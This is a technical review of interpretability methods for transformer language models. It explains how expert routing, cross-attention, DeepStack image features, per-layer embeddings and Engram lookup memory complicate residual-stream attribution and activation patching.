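In *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) tested whether a layer's effect comes from one expert or several. They added noise to the embeddings of a fact's subject, which reduced the model's preference for the true answer over a false one. They then restored parts of the clean run at the last token. An expert's patch was the difference between its weighted writes in the clean and noisy runs, with the write counted as zero if the expert did not run. They left the other experts' weights unchanged.

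In Qwen3-30B-A3B, restoring the whole output of layer 44 recovered 0.901 logits on 128 test facts. Restoring one expert's write recovered 0.463 logits, about 51% as much. This was 0.400 more than the average for the other active experts in the layer. The patch did not help when it came from a different fact.

Mixtral gave a different result. Restoring layer 19 recovered 0.457 logits, but the expert that Lu and colleagues had selected on separate facts recovered only 0.099, less than its active partner did on average. The router's chosen pair of experts outperformed other pairs. The two models differ in too many ways to attribute this difference to the number of experts, but the result shows that the effect of a successful patch to an MoE layer need not come from a single expert.

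Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, argue that experts are good units for interpretation. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect 58 concepts from a few neurons at a time. Across 12 models, probes on single neurons inside experts detected these concepts better than probes on single neurons in dense MLPs. The advantage was largest in models that run a small fraction of their experts. The comparison used the best layer for each concept and, in MoE models, the best expert, so the MoE scores were selected from many more probes.

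They then asked a language model to describe each expert from 20 passages. They ranked passages by the largest value of g_e(x)‖E_e(x)‖, the length of the vector the expert writes, because the router can select an expert that then writes almost nothing. A second language model used each description to distinguish passages on which that expert was active from passages on which other experts were active. Most descriptions had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, above 0.8. The experts often appeared to have narrow roles, such as closing brackets in LaTeX code.

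To test the descriptions further, Herbst and colleagues wrote new sentences for 30 experts in OLMoE, a model that runs 8 of 64 experts per layer. For an expert that completes idioms, they might test whether it promotes "room" after "the elephant in the". They ranked all the experts in the layer by direct logit attribution to the expected word, and in most cases the expert came first or in the top eight. On sentences written for other experts, the router selected it 20% of the time.

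Herbst and colleagues call this causal evidence, but it involves no intervention. A place in the top eight is also weak evidence in OLMoE, because the 56 experts that don't run contribute zero, and any selected expert with a positive contribution is therefore in the top eight automatically. First place is more informative. The control sentences mainly show that the router is selective.

Knockouts give more direct evidence that a single expert can matter. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) zeroed the weights of one expert and found that the probability of "brain" after "The patient was diagnosed with a serious" fell from 15.6% to 3.9%.

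### What the router can and cannot read

Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, start from the router instead. Its scores are a linear function of its input, so it can respond only to directions that its rows span. A singular value decomposition of the router matrix R gives an orthonormal basis V for those directions and splits the stream into two parts:

```
R       = U S Vᵀ
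h_vis   = V Vᵀ h           the part the router reads
h_blind = h − V Vᵀ h       the part it does not read, so R h_blind = 0
```

The experts still process both parts. The visible part has at most as many dimensions as there are experts, so at most 128 of 2,048 dimensions in Qwen3-30B-A3B and 32 of 2,880 in gpt-oss-20b.

Ye and colleagues trained probes on each part in six models to predict the highest-scoring expert. Probes on the visible part were about 99% accurate for the current layer, which follows almost by definition, but only about 35% accurate for the next layer. Probes on the invisible part were 65–75% accurate for the next layer. They were also about 67% accurate for the current layer, even though the invisible part has no influence on that layer's router scores. A successful probe on the stream is therefore weak evidence about what the router uses.

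Information about language, token identity and position was mostly in the invisible part, especially in the middle layers. This could be partly because the invisible part is much larger. Comparing the visible part with random subspaces of the same size would help show how much of the difference is due to size.

The split is exact for a router that reads h directly. In a pre-norm model, the router reads a normalized copy, and the invisible part affects the scale of that copy. Suppose the stream is (3, 4), and the router scores one expert by the first normalized coordinate and gives another a score of zero. The second coordinate is invisible to the router, but removing it reduces the stream's RMS from 3.54 to 2.12. The first expert's score then rises from 0.85 to 1.41, and its weight from 0.70 to 0.80. The ranking of experts stays the same unless the router adds a fixed bias to each score.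 A researcher who wants to steer a model without changing its routing therefore has to check the experts' weights as well as which experts are selected, and has to check later routers too, because they read different directions.

### Whether an expert is an interpretable unit

Ye and colleagues conclude that individual experts are polysemantic (they respond to unrelated concepts) and that a token's path through the experts in several layers is a better unit of analysis. In gpt-oss-20b, tokens with the same highest-scoring experts from layer 8 to layer 16 often shared a meaning across languages, as with "overseas" and its Chinese equivalents.

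In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) reached a similar view of experts by a different method, using sparse autoencoders, which are trained to reconstruct an activation from a small number of features in a large dictionary. For each expert, they found the 20 features that best predicted whether the router would select it, and grouped the features by meaning into about 50 clusters. An expert's 20 features fell into an average of 11.3 clusters in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE, compared with one cluster if each expert had a single coherent domain and about 16.6 if features were assigned at random. The features were therefore more related than chance would predict but far from a single topic; one expert, for example, responded to both C preprocessor directives and herbs and spices.

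RouterInterp turns such features into a description. For each of 45 features per expert, it collects passages where the feature is active and the router selects the expert, along with passages where the feature is active but the router does not. A language model summarizes the contrast, and another uses the summary to predict the routing of new text. Lasy and colleagues compared this with the method from Herbst and colleagues and with a lookup table of each expert's most frequent tokens:

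| Method | Mean F1, gpt-oss-20b | Mean F1, OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| RouterInterp | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Herbst and colleagues' method | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Token lookup | 0.30 | 0.34 |

These scores are much lower than the 0.8 that Herbst and colleagues reported, but the tests differ. Herbst and colleagues used equal numbers of positive and negative passages, so always answering "active" would score 0.67. Only 15% of the passages in the RouterInterp test were positive, so the same strategy would score 0.26. Herbst and colleagues also drew their positive passages from those where the expert wrote most strongly, and accepted looser matches.

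The two methods also differ in that Herbst and colleagues explain where an expert writes strongly, while Lasy and colleagues explain when the router selects it. If an expert received many kinds of token but wrote strongly on only one, a narrow label for its strongest writes and a long list of routing conditions would both be accurate. But the narrow label would be a poor guide to what the expert does on an ordinary token.

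Other evidence also suggests that an expert usually has more than one function. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) found that different subject domains use largely different neurons, even within the experts they share. So an expert's total write can come from different internal computations on different texts, although the total is exact each time.

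Expert identity is still useful. Bistras and Johnson trained a separate feature dictionary for each expert in one layer of Gemma 4 26B-A4B. The dictionaries explained 51.8% of the variance in the experts' weighted outputs, compared with 38.7% when the assignment of experts to dictionaries changed with every sequence. Part of the advantage comes from the architecture, since each expert can write to at most 704 of the stream's 2,816 dimensions. Bistras and Johnson have not tested whether people can interpret the features.

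## Cross-attention to a second input

Some transformers process a second input, such as an image or an audio recording, in a separate network and read the result through cross-attention. This adds a third kind of write to the residual stream. The sum stays exact if it includes this write, but code for text-only models usually includes only the self-attention and MLP writes. *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (Lin, Basu et al., 2025) notes that research on text-only models has mainly divided each layer into attention and an MLP.

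### The third term

In ordinary attention, or self-attention, a head compares a query from the current token's stream with keys from the current and earlier tokens. It uses the resulting weights to average those tokens' values. In cross-attention, the query still comes from the stream of the decoder, the network that produces the output, but the keys and values come from the encoder, another network that has already processed the second input.

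Let e_j be the encoder's final state at position j. A pre-norm decoder block then computes:

```
m_l = h_(l-1) + a_l          self-attention over decoder tokens
n_l = m_l + c_l              cross-attention over encoder states
h_l = n_l + f_l              MLP, which reads norm(n_l)

h_L = h_0 + Σ (a_l + c_l + f_l),   l = 1 ... L
```

Leaving out biases, the new term at decoder position i is a weighted sum over encoder states:

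```
c_l = Σ A_ij^h · e_j W_V^h W_O^h      over encoder positions j and heads h
```

The decoder's stream affects this write only through the weights A. The vectors being averaged come entirely from the encoder.

### Encoder-decoder models and gated layers

T5, which turns one text into another, and Whisper, which transcribes speech, have cross-attention in every decoder block. *Application of Whisper in Clinical Practice* (2025) describes Whisper's decoder blocks as mirroring its encoder blocks, with a cross-attention layer added. Both models add the cross-attention output to the residual stream without a gate.

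In *Flamingo*, Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues (2022) instead added cross-attention to a pretrained language model without changing its weights. They inserted new blocks between the existing ones, each with a cross-attention layer and an MLP, and multiplied the new layers' outputs by tanh(α), where α is a learned number that starts at zero. Because tanh(0) is 0, the new blocks initially add nothing to the residual stream, so the model starts training with exactly the same behavior as the original.

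Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision has the same kind of gate. In the code of vLLM, a program for running language models, each cross-attention layer computes the following, where E is the set of image states:

```
m   =  h + r · tanh(α_attn) · CrossAttn( N_1(h), E )
h'  =  m + r · tanh(α_mlp)  · MLP( N_2(m) )
```

The factor r is 0 for text tokens that have no image to attend to and 1 for the others. A hook on the cross-attention module records its output before r and tanh(α_attn) are applied. If tanh(α_attn) is 0.25, the recorded vector is four times as long as the one added to the residual stream, and if α_attn is negative, the two point in opposite directions. The gates are the same for every input after training, so one can fold them into the neighbouring weights, as with a residual multiplier.

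These layers contain no self-attention. They are separate entries in the model's list of layers, and the configuration sets their positions. GitCode's *Hugging Face Transformers 中的 Mllama*, a guide to the reference code, gives the default positions as 3, 8, 13, 18, 23, 28, 33 and 38, counting from zero. These are evenly spaced, as *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes. That paper also explains that the keys and values combine features from several layers of the image encoder, so tracing them back means following more than one encoder state.

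### What a two-term template leaves out

The two-dimensional example can include a cross-attention write. The embedding is still (1, 0), self-attention writes (1, 2), and the output direction is (1, 1). Cross-attention then adds (0, 1), making the stream (2, 3). The MLP's neuron subtracts 1 from the second coordinate and outputs 2, so the MLP writes (6, −2). The final stream is (8, 1), and the logit is 9.

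| Term | All writes recorded | Cross-attention not recorded | Attention found by subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Self-attention | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Cross-attention | 1 | missing | missing |
| MLP | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 9 | 8 | 9 |

If the hooks record only self-attention and the MLP, the missing cross-attention write leaves 1 logit unexplained. The block changes the stream by (7, 1), which has length 7.07, and the missing write has length 1, so the reconstruction check gives a relative error of 1/7.07, or 0.14. This is well above float32 rounding error.

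The last column shows an error that the reconstruction check misses. The researcher subtracts the stream entering the block from the stream entering the MLP and labels the difference "attention". That difference, (1, 3), contains both attention writes, so the total is still correct. Dividing it among the decoder's tokens would then attribute information from the image or recording to the text. Comparing the difference with the recorded output of the self-attention module would reveal the error.

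Where the remainder appears depends on the design. In Whisper, it appears within each decoder block. In Llama 3.2 Vision, if a script records only the self-attention layers, the remainder appears between blocks and includes what the cross-attention layer's MLP adds to the residual stream.

Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Transcription*, collected 102 Japanese and English utterances that tended to make Whisper repeat a word or phrase many times. In each of the decoder's 32 layers, they replaced the output of self-attention, cross-attention or the MLP with its value from clean, non-repetitive audio, or with zero. Replacing cross-attention had a larger effect than replacing either of the other two.

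Patching cross-attention in layer 23 stopped the repetition in 76% of cases, and patching it in layer 18 stopped it in a further 13%. Changing self-attention or the MLPs had no measurable effect. A researcher using a two-term template, with only self-attention and MLP outputs, would have found no decoder component that controlled the repetition.

Patching just one of the decoder's 640 cross-attention heads, in layer 18, suppressed repetition by 78.1%. Since patching layer 23 alone fixed 76%, many utterances must have responded to either patch, so the percentages are not separate shares of the cause. Both figures may be somewhat optimistic because they are the best results from a search over many layers and heads on a small set of utterances.

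### Prompts without an image

A two-term list can pass the reconstruction check on a text-only prompt because software such as vLLM can skip the cross-attention layers when there is no image. For text-only generation with Llama 3.2 Vision, Hugging Face recommends a separate class that doesn't load the image encoder. Tests of hooks that use only that class would never include a cross-attention write. T5 and Whisper are less prone to this problem because their decoders normally receive encoder states.

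Skipping layers can also misalign saved hidden states. The code in *MOSS-VL-Base-0408 / modeling_moss_vl.py*, a Hugging Face page for a vision-language model with similar gated layers, skips cross-attention layers on text-only input and saves no hidden state for them. With Llama 3.2 Vision's layer positions, the tenth saved state after the embedding would come from layer 9 on a prompt with an image but from layer 11 on one without. Subtracting the two prompts' saved states entry by entry would compare different layers without raising an error.

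In Flamingo, a text token cross-attends only to the most recent image before it, so tokens before the first image receive no cross-attention write. The check should therefore include tokens that come after an image.

This rule also affects attribution when there are several images. Flamingo's score for captioning photographs rose from 84.3 with no example images to 113.8 with 32 captioned examples. While the model wrote the new caption, its cross-attention could read only the new photograph. Any help from the earlier images had to come through self-attention to the text around them, so cross-attention terms at the caption's tokens would attribute none of the caption to those images.

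### Following credit into the encoder

Direct logit attribution can divide a cross-attention write among encoder positions, just as it divides a self-attention write among tokens. Suppose the write (0, 1) in the example comes from two encoder positions, each with an attention weight of 0.5, and their vectors after the value and output matrices are (0, 4) and (0, −2). The positions then contribute +2 and −1 to the logit, despite their equal attention weights.

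Attention weights alone are therefore an incomplete guide to what the decoder used. Papi, Fucci and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models*, compared them with saliency maps, which estimate how strongly each part of the input affects the output. Cross-attention captured only about 50% of the relevance of the audio input. It captured at most 52–75% even when compared with the saliency of the encoder's output, which leaves out mixing inside the encoder. Some of the disagreement may come from errors in the saliency estimates.

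An encoder state is also a sum of writes, because the encoder has its own residual stream. Let z be one encoder write at position j, γ the gain of the encoder's final norm and ρ_j its scale. With the attention weights and scales frozen, and leaving out mean subtraction, the direct contribution of z to a decoder logit is:

```
Σ A_ij^(l,h) · ( (γ * z) / ρ_j ) W_V^(l,h) W_O^(l,h) · u / ρ      over decoder layers l and heads h
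```

Here u and ρ are the decoder's output direction and final scale, as before. The encoder write reaches the logit through every cross-attention head in every decoder layer, and each head reads a different direction. Adding these terms over all encoder writes gives position j's direct contribution. The formula leaves out the write's influence on the attention weights and its effects through later encoder and decoder components.

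Position j in the encoder may also represent more than the sound at that moment, because the encoder's self-attention has already mixed information across the recording. Glazer and colleagues tested this with 700 synthetic sentences containing an unexpected word, such as "white lice" where a listener would expect "white rice". Whisper transcribed the expected word instead in 153 cases. The researchers then replaced activations in individual components with activations from white noise.

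At least one patch restored the spoken word in 136 of the 153 cases. Encoder patches did so in 130 cases and decoder patches in 126. The encoder therefore seems to add expectations from context, so it would be wrong to stop the attribution at its output and call the result acoustic evidence. The success rates are weaker evidence about any one component, because Glazer and colleagues tried many patches on each sentence.

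### Reading encoder states with the decoder

Applying the logit lens to the encoder means multiplying its states by the decoder's output matrix. The usual justification for the lens does not apply here, because encoder states enter the decoder's residual stream only after a cross-attention head's value and output matrices have transformed them.

One can rotate all the final encoder states and apply the inverse rotation to the cross-attention key and value matrices without changing the decoder's output, but the logit lens would give different tokens for the rotated states. The encoder and decoder streams can also have different widths, in which case the decoder's unembedding matrix can't be applied to the encoder states. If the widths match, the logit lens will return tokens, but they may be meaningless.

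Langedijk, Mohebbi and colleagues (2023), in *DecoderLens*, avoided this problem by using the whole decoder to read the encoder. Their method takes the states after encoder layer i, applies the encoder's final norm, and gives them to the decoder in place of the usual encoder output:

```
normal output     =  Decoder( norm( Encoder_n(input) ) )
DecoderLens at i  =  Decoder( norm( Encoder_i(input) ) )
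```

The decoder then generates a complete answer through its own cross-attention matrices. The method needs no additional training, but it assumes that intermediate encoder states are similar enough to the final ones for the decoder to use.

Langedijk and colleagues applied it to several models. They asked versions of Flan-T5, a T5 model trained to follow instructions, for the capitals of 193 countries. With normally capitalized questions, an intermediate encoder layer gave more correct answers than the last layer in all three sizes tested. With lowercase questions, the last layer was best. For the capital of Colombia, one model produced "The capital of Colombia is Bogotá" from layer 12, "Buenos Aires" from layer 19 and "bogota" from layer 24.

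They also tested Whisper on 100 sentences in each of nine languages. In an example from the 24-layer medium model, the first seven encoder layers gave empty output. Layer 15 produced almost the whole sentence, with "not news" in place of "not in use", and layer 21 corrected the mistake.

Glazer and colleagues used the same procedure, which they call Encoder Lens, on the 32-layer Whisper-large-v3 and got later and less orderly results. Most readings up to layer 22 were empty or only punctuation. Some later layers gave fluent sentences that matched only the beginning of the recording. For example, when a speaker said "Yes, I need repose", the reading at layer 26 was "Yes, I need to go to the bathroom." The readings began to get repetitive from layer 27 and became reliable only in the last two layers.

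Fluent output is weak evidence about the encoder, because the decoder can produce it on its own. Langedijk and colleagues showed this on a small model they trained to solve logic formulas, with an encoder 128 dimensions wide and a decoder 64 wide. When they gave the decoder random noise instead of encoder states, it still listed variables and truth values in the correct format. An empty or wrong reading is also ambiguous, because the encoder layer may lack the information or may represent it in a way the decoder cannot read.

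### Later layers can read the input again

In a model with only self-attention, replacing the stream at every position after some layer replaces all the information that later layers receive about the prompt. In a cross-attention model, the same patch leaves part of the original input in place, because later layers can read the encoder states again.

Suppose a model has two cross-attention layers. Each adds 1 to a logit when the model sees image A and subtracts 1 when it sees image B, and there are no indirect effects. Switching the image from A to B lowers the logit by 4. If we keep image A but replace the whole decoder stream between the two layers with the stream from the image-B run, the logit falls by only 2, because the second layer still reads image A. The other half of the image's effect enters the stream at the second layer, after the patch, but a researcher might wrongly conclude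 that it never passed through the stream.

*Efficient LLaMA-3.2-Vision by Trimming Cross-attended Visual Features* (2025) found that the same image tokens attracted the most attention in successive cross-attention layers of the 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 Vision, which is evidence of repeated reading. Attention weights do not show whether the later readings matter, but researchers can test this by switching layers off.

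Palacios, Basile and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction*, did this in the 90-billion-parameter version. They kept cross-attention active only in chosen layers and tested the model on seven benchmarks, with up to 5,000 questions from each:

| Cross-attention layers kept | Average score relative to the full model |
|---|---|
| Those within layers 10–65 | 103.5% |
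| Only those outside layers 10–65 | 39.5% |
| Those within layers 15–65 | 99.8% |
| Only those outside layers 15–65 | 44.6% |

(The last row leaves out two benchmarks with missing results.) The model lost nothing on average when it could not read the image before layer 10, so it either didn't need to read the image that early or could get the same information later. It scored only 39.5% when it could read the image in the outer layers but not the middle ones. Two other models that Palacios and colleagues tested, InternVL2-8B and LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B, kept about 47% and 45% of their scores on the same seven benchmarks with no image at all. Llama's 39.5% may therefore mean that the outer layers alone gave it little usable information about the image, although its own score without an image would be a better comparison.

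To remove the image's influence after a given layer, a researcher has to patch the decoder's stream and also intervene on later cross-attention layers. The researcher can either replace the encoder states those layers read, including any keys and values cached for generation, or replace the layers' cross-attention writes. Skipping the whole gated layer is a broader intervention because it also removes the write of the layer's MLP, which reads the text as well as the image.

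## Features and embeddings added partway through the network

Some models add vectors to the residual stream that come from neither attention nor an MLP, such as image features or entries from a lookup table. *N-Gram Memories at Two Bits* (2026) gives a general form for lookup tables that also fits the other designs in this section:

```
h' = h + R( h, e(x) )
```

Here x is the model's input, e(x) is a vector retrieved or computed from it, and R is an operation that may depend on the stream h. If the list of writes includes this term, the final stream is still an exact sum. But e(x) bypasses the earlier blocks, so, as with cross-attention, replacing the stream at one layer doesn't replace everything that later layers receive about the input.

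### Image features after the first three blocks

Many vision-language models turn an image into a series of vectors, substitute these for the embeddings of placeholder tokens, and process them like text. *DeepStack* (2024) proposed feeding further image vectors into deeper layers through a residual connection, which gives the model more visual detail without lengthening the sequence.

Qwen3-VL, a family of open-weight vision-language models, uses a version of this design. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), the model takes features from three levels of its image encoder, passes each set through its own small MLP, and adds the results to the hidden states of the first three language layers. *Qwen3-VL*, a documentation page from Hugging Face, gives encoder layers 8, 16 and 24 as the defaults. The features from the encoder's last layer enter in the usual way, as h_0. If d_l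 stands for the features added after block l, then at an image position:

```
h_l = h_(l-1) + a_l + f_l + d_l      l = 1, 2, 3
h_l = h_(l-1) + a_l + f_l            l > 3

h_L = h_0 + d_1 + d_2 + d_3 + Σ (a_l + f_l)
```

The features depend on the image but not on the stream. At text positions they are zero.

The features are added outside the block. In vLLM's code, the main loop adds them after the block returns its output. The reference code does the same, but only at image and video positions. The recorded output of each of the first three blocks therefore differs from the next block's input only at those positions, and only the between-block comparison can detect this difference.

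vLLM's version has a further trap. Each block returns two tensors that sum to the stream, namely the MLP's output and everything before it, and the loop adds the image features to the first. A researcher who records that tensor as the next block receives it will credit the image features to the MLP.

Two programs have already differed in which vector they record. ardenma (2026), in *Add Qwen3VL Eagle3 Inference Support*, wanted to speed up Qwen3-VL with a small model that drafts tokens from the large model's hidden states. SGLang, which would run both models, recorded those states before the DeepStack addition, while the small model's training code recorded them after it. ardenma avoided the mismatch by starting the recording after the additions. A probe trained with one program and applied with the other would have the same problem, and checking the vectors' shapes would not reveal it because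 they would match.

Direct logit attribution for an answer starts at the last text token, where no image features are added, so the usual list of writes to the residual stream is complete there. Information from the image reaches the answer through attention to image tokens, and decomposing the residual stream at those tokens requires adding d_1, d_2 and d_3 to the list.

### Feeding a model two versions of an image

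In *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, Du, Nian and colleagues (2026) tested which image input determines the model's answer by making the inputs conflict. They took 64 photographs and recolored two objects in each from red to blue, one at a time, producing 128 edits. They inserted features from the edited image at the object's tokens, either in the initial input or in all the later additions, and asked the model for the object's color.

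| Model | Answers changed by the initial input | Answers changed by the later additions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 81 of 124 | 0 of 124 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 93 of 126 | 0 of 126 |
| Original DeepStack model (7B) | 6 of 128 | 80 of 128 |

Patching the image embeddings at the first layer would therefore miss most of the effect in the original DeepStack model, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the color was not stored at those tokens. The same patch works much better in Qwen3-VL. The two designs differ in their features, training and number of additions, so Du and colleagues can't say which difference is responsible. In the original model, the later additions carry a higher-resolution view of the image than the initial input does.

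The features Qwen3-VL adds at later layers still affect its answers in some conditions. On synthetic images of striped shapes, conflicting later features changed 20% of Qwen3-VL-32B's answers about stripe direction when the initial input was sharp and 81% when it was slightly blurred, although the blur alone caused no errors. The later features were identical in both cases, but their average effect on the score for the new answer rose from 8.8 to 27.6 with the blur. The two inputs therefore have non-additive effects on the answer, even though they are summed in the residual stream.

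Du and colleagues also removed each input and measured accuracy on questions about object attributes in 1,000 other images. They replaced the removed features either with zeros or with their average over 48 images:

| Initial input | Later additions | Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3-VL-32B | Granite Vision | Original DeepStack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | Image | 72.5% | 72.8% | 73.3% | 79.5% |
| Image | Zeros | 72.2% | 71.9% | 51.6% | 77.9% |
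| Image | Average | 72.0% | 72.7% | 58.8% | 75.7% |
| Zeros | Image | 54.5% | 67.6% | 11.7% | 76.1% |
| Average | Image | 50.5% | 65.4% | 69.8% | 29.4% |

The value used to replace an input can reverse the conclusion about whether the model needs it. Replacing the initial input with zeros makes it seem essential to Granite Vision and almost irrelevant to the original DeepStack model, while replacing it with averages suggests the reverse. In the original DeepStack model, the later additions decided most color conflicts, but zeroing them lowered the score by only 1.65 points because either input was enough to answer these questions. Removing an input therefore tests whether the model can answer without it, not which input determines the answer when a patched-in image creates a conflict.

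Patching the stream after the third addition replaces both kinds of input at the image positions. But text tokens that follow the image have already attended to the original image in blocks 1 to 3. To swap the whole image, one can run the encoder on the new image or replace h_0, d_1, d_2 and d_3 together.

### Per-layer embeddings in Gemma

Google's Gemma 3n and the two smaller Gemma 4 models, E2B and E4B, have an extra embedding table for each block. These tables are large. Raschka, who wrote his own implementation of the Gemma 4 models, gives E2B's size as 5.1 billion parameters with embeddings and 2.3 billion without.

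The model prepares the vectors for all blocks before the first block runs. In vLLM's code for Gemma 3n, it looks up the token in each block's table, projects the initial embedding into the same space, normalizes the projection, and adds the two. Each block then uses its own vector, e_l. With T_l for the table, W_l, G_l and U_l for learned matrices, act for a nonlinear function and * for entry-by-entry multiplication:

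```
e_l = ( T_l[token] + norm( W_l h_0 ) ) / √2
s_l = h_(l-1) + a_l + f_l
p_l = norm( U_l ( act( G_l s_l ) * e_l ) )
h_l = s_l + p_l
```

The last three lines follow Raschka's description of Gemma 4 but leave out the multiplier that Gemma 4 applies to the whole stream. The state after attention and the MLP gates the token's vector, and the model then projects the result back to the stream's width, normalizes it and adds it to the stream. This addition is part of the block, so a missing p_l shows up in the within-block comparison. Gemma 3n computes p_l in much the same way but keeps four streams and adds p_l to three of them.

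The term p_l depends on context, unlike a pure embedding, because the gate reads the stream and so the same token can produce different writes in different contexts. It also differs from an attention or MLP write because e_l comes from outside the current stream. Even if an intervention erased every trace of the token from the stream, p_l would still carry information about it.

The norm at the end discards the length of its input, so the gate controls the direction of the write but has little control over its size.

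A decomposition that counts only the initial embedding omits one write per block, or 35 in E2B. It also understates the token's direct contribution to the logits, because the token's table entries contribute through every p_l. Calculating the MLP's write by subtraction hides the omission, as it does with cross-attention, because the result includes the omitted write. The MLP then appears to store information about the token that is actually in the table.

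Including p_l as its own term makes the total correct, but the credit for p_l can be divided in more than one way. With the gate and the norm's scale frozen, p_l is linear in e_l, so all the credit goes to the token and splits exactly between the table entry and the projected embedding. One could instead freeze e_l and credit whatever set the gate. The choice is a convention, as it is for the gate and value of an MLP neuron.

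### A replaced embedding whose copy stays behind

A simpler design adds the initial embedding itself again at later layers. The open-source training project modded-nanoGPT has used this in small language models. Before each block, the model mixes the current stream with the original embedding, using learned numbers λ_l and μ_l that are the same for every input:

```
in_l = λ_l h_(l-1) + μ_l h_0
h_l  = in_l + a_l + f_l
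```

The final stream is still an exact sum, but the coefficient on h_0 is no longer 1. It starts at 1, and each block multiplies it by λ_l and adds μ_l. With 12 blocks, and λ_l = 1 and μ_l = 0.1 in every block, the final stream contains 2.2 times h_0. Direct logit attribution that counts h_0 only once would miss more than half of the embedding's direct contribution. The between-block discrepancy would point along h_0 at every position, which makes the cause easy to recognize.

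The two-dimensional example shows how such copies affect patching. The current token, A, has the embedding (1, 0). Attention adds (1, 2) from an earlier token, and the MLP adds (3, −1). The block now also adds a copy of the embedding, (1, 0), and a table entry for token A, also (1, 0). With no gate or norm, the final stream is (7, 1), and the output direction (1, 1) gives a logit of 8.

Token B has the embedding (−1, 0) and the table entry (−1, 0). Suppose attention writes the same vector for either token. The MLP's write also stays the same, because its neuron reads only the second coordinate. A researcher can replace A with B at three places:

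| What the researcher replaces | Initial embedding | Copy | Table entry | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A | A | A | 8 |
| Input to the first block | B | A | A | 6 |
| Output of the embedding layer | B | B | A | 4 |
| Token ID | B | B | B | 2 |

Changing the token lowers the logit by 6, but patching the input to the first block lowers it by only 2. Before that patch, the model has copied token A's embedding and looked up its table entry, and it adds both after the patch. Patching the output of the embedding layer also updates the copy, but not the table entry, which the model looks up by token ID.

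Gemma 3n has both kinds of leftover, since e_l combines a projection of h_0 with a table entry. The incomplete replacement follows from its equations, while Du and colleagues showed the equivalent failure for image features experimentally. Gradient methods such as integrated gradients often give a model embedding vectors instead of token IDs. The Gemma 3n code then omits the table entry from e_l unless the caller supplies it separately. The model still runs, but the gradients are those of a model without its tables.

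vLLM's Gemma 3n code looks up entry 0 for any token ID outside the table, so swapping one such token for another does not change the lookup result.

One test for these side channels uses two prompts of the same length. The researcher patches the entire stream at one layer, at every position, from the second prompt into the first. In a plain transformer, this reproduces the second prompt's logits, apart from rounding. In the example, it gives 6 instead of 2. Unlike the reconstruction check, this test doesn't require a list of writes, so it can reveal an input path that the researcher didn't know about.

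### Engram's lookup memory

DeepSeek's Engram looks up short sequences of tokens instead of single tokens. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* that ordinary transformers waste their early layers on recognizing fixed phrases. In an example they reproduce from earlier work, the state at "Wales" in "Diana, Princess of Wales" represented a country in the first layers and the person only at layer 6. A lookup table could supply the same information in one step.

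At each position, Engram takes the last two tokens and the last three, after merging variants such as upper and lower case. It converts each sequence into addresses in several large tables and joins the retrieved vectors into one long vector e. With d for the width of the stream, it then computes:

```
α  = sigmoid( norm(h) · norm( W_K e ) / √d )      gate, between 0 and 1
v  = α · W_V e
Y  = SiLU( Conv( norm(v) ) ) + v
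h' = h + Y
```

Conv is a convolution that combines a position's vector with those from 3, 6 and 9 positions earlier, and SiLU is a nonlinear function. Engram-27B, the main test model, adds Y before attention in blocks 2 and 15. Its four residual streams all receive the same W_V e, but each has its own gate.

DeepSeek has since put Engram into a much larger model. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes two modules at the same depths, with 196 billion parameters of lookup memory in total. This version adds four-token sequences and removes the convolution. *NGM* (2026) lists Qwen3.8-Flash-Next as another model with similar gated lookups. *Let the Gate Decide* (2026) compares DeepSeek's version with one from Qwen and reports that Qwen kept the convolution. Researchers therefore can't assume that Engram-style modules in different models use the same equation.

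In DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, e consists of 24 retrieved vectors, from eight lookups for each of three sequence lengths. Because W_V is linear, the write is one gate times a sum of 24 vectors, so direct logit attribution can credit each table entry separately. With the convolution, SiLU prevents an exact split of the first part of Y. Even when the split is exact, credit for a table entry isn't always credit for one phrase, because unrelated sequences can share an entry.

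In an ordinary decoder, earlier tokens affect the current position only through attention, so methods that trace credit back to tokens follow the attention weights. Engram also breaks this assumption, because it reads the IDs of the two previous tokens directly. In Engram-27B, the convolution extends this reach to 11 tokens back, because it also uses the three-token sequence that ends 9 positions earlier. Attention-based tracing would miss these connections even if the list of writes to the residual stream were complete.

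Engram's lookup addresses depend only on token IDs, so patching or adding noise to an embedding doesn't change the retrieved vectors. Lu and colleagues, for example, tested factual recall in mixture-of-experts models by adding noise to the embeddings of a fact's subject. In a model with Engram, the noisy run could still retrieve information about the subject from the table. Replacing the token IDs would avoid the problem but would also change the lookups at the next two or three positions.

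The gate may offer some protection, because Cheng and colleagues designed it to close when the memory and the context disagree. Suppose the two added vectors in the worked example had a gate equal to a fifth of the stream's first coordinate. Patching the first block's input would reduce the gate from 1 to 0.6, and the logit would be 5.2 instead of 6. Replacing the token ID would give 2.8, so most of the error would remain.

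### What the Engram measurements support

Cheng and colleagues tested what Engram-27B uses its memory for by setting the memory module's output to zero in the trained model. The model kept only 29–44% of its performance on tests of factual knowledge but 81–93% on reading comprehension. An analysis of factual recall that omits Engram's write would therefore miss a major term in the residual stream.

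They caution that the model never trained without its memory, so part of the loss could come from the disruption itself. The replacement value had a large effect in Du and colleagues' experiment, which is a good reason to take this seriously. The same disruption affected both kinds of task, so the contrast between them is more informative than either figure alone.

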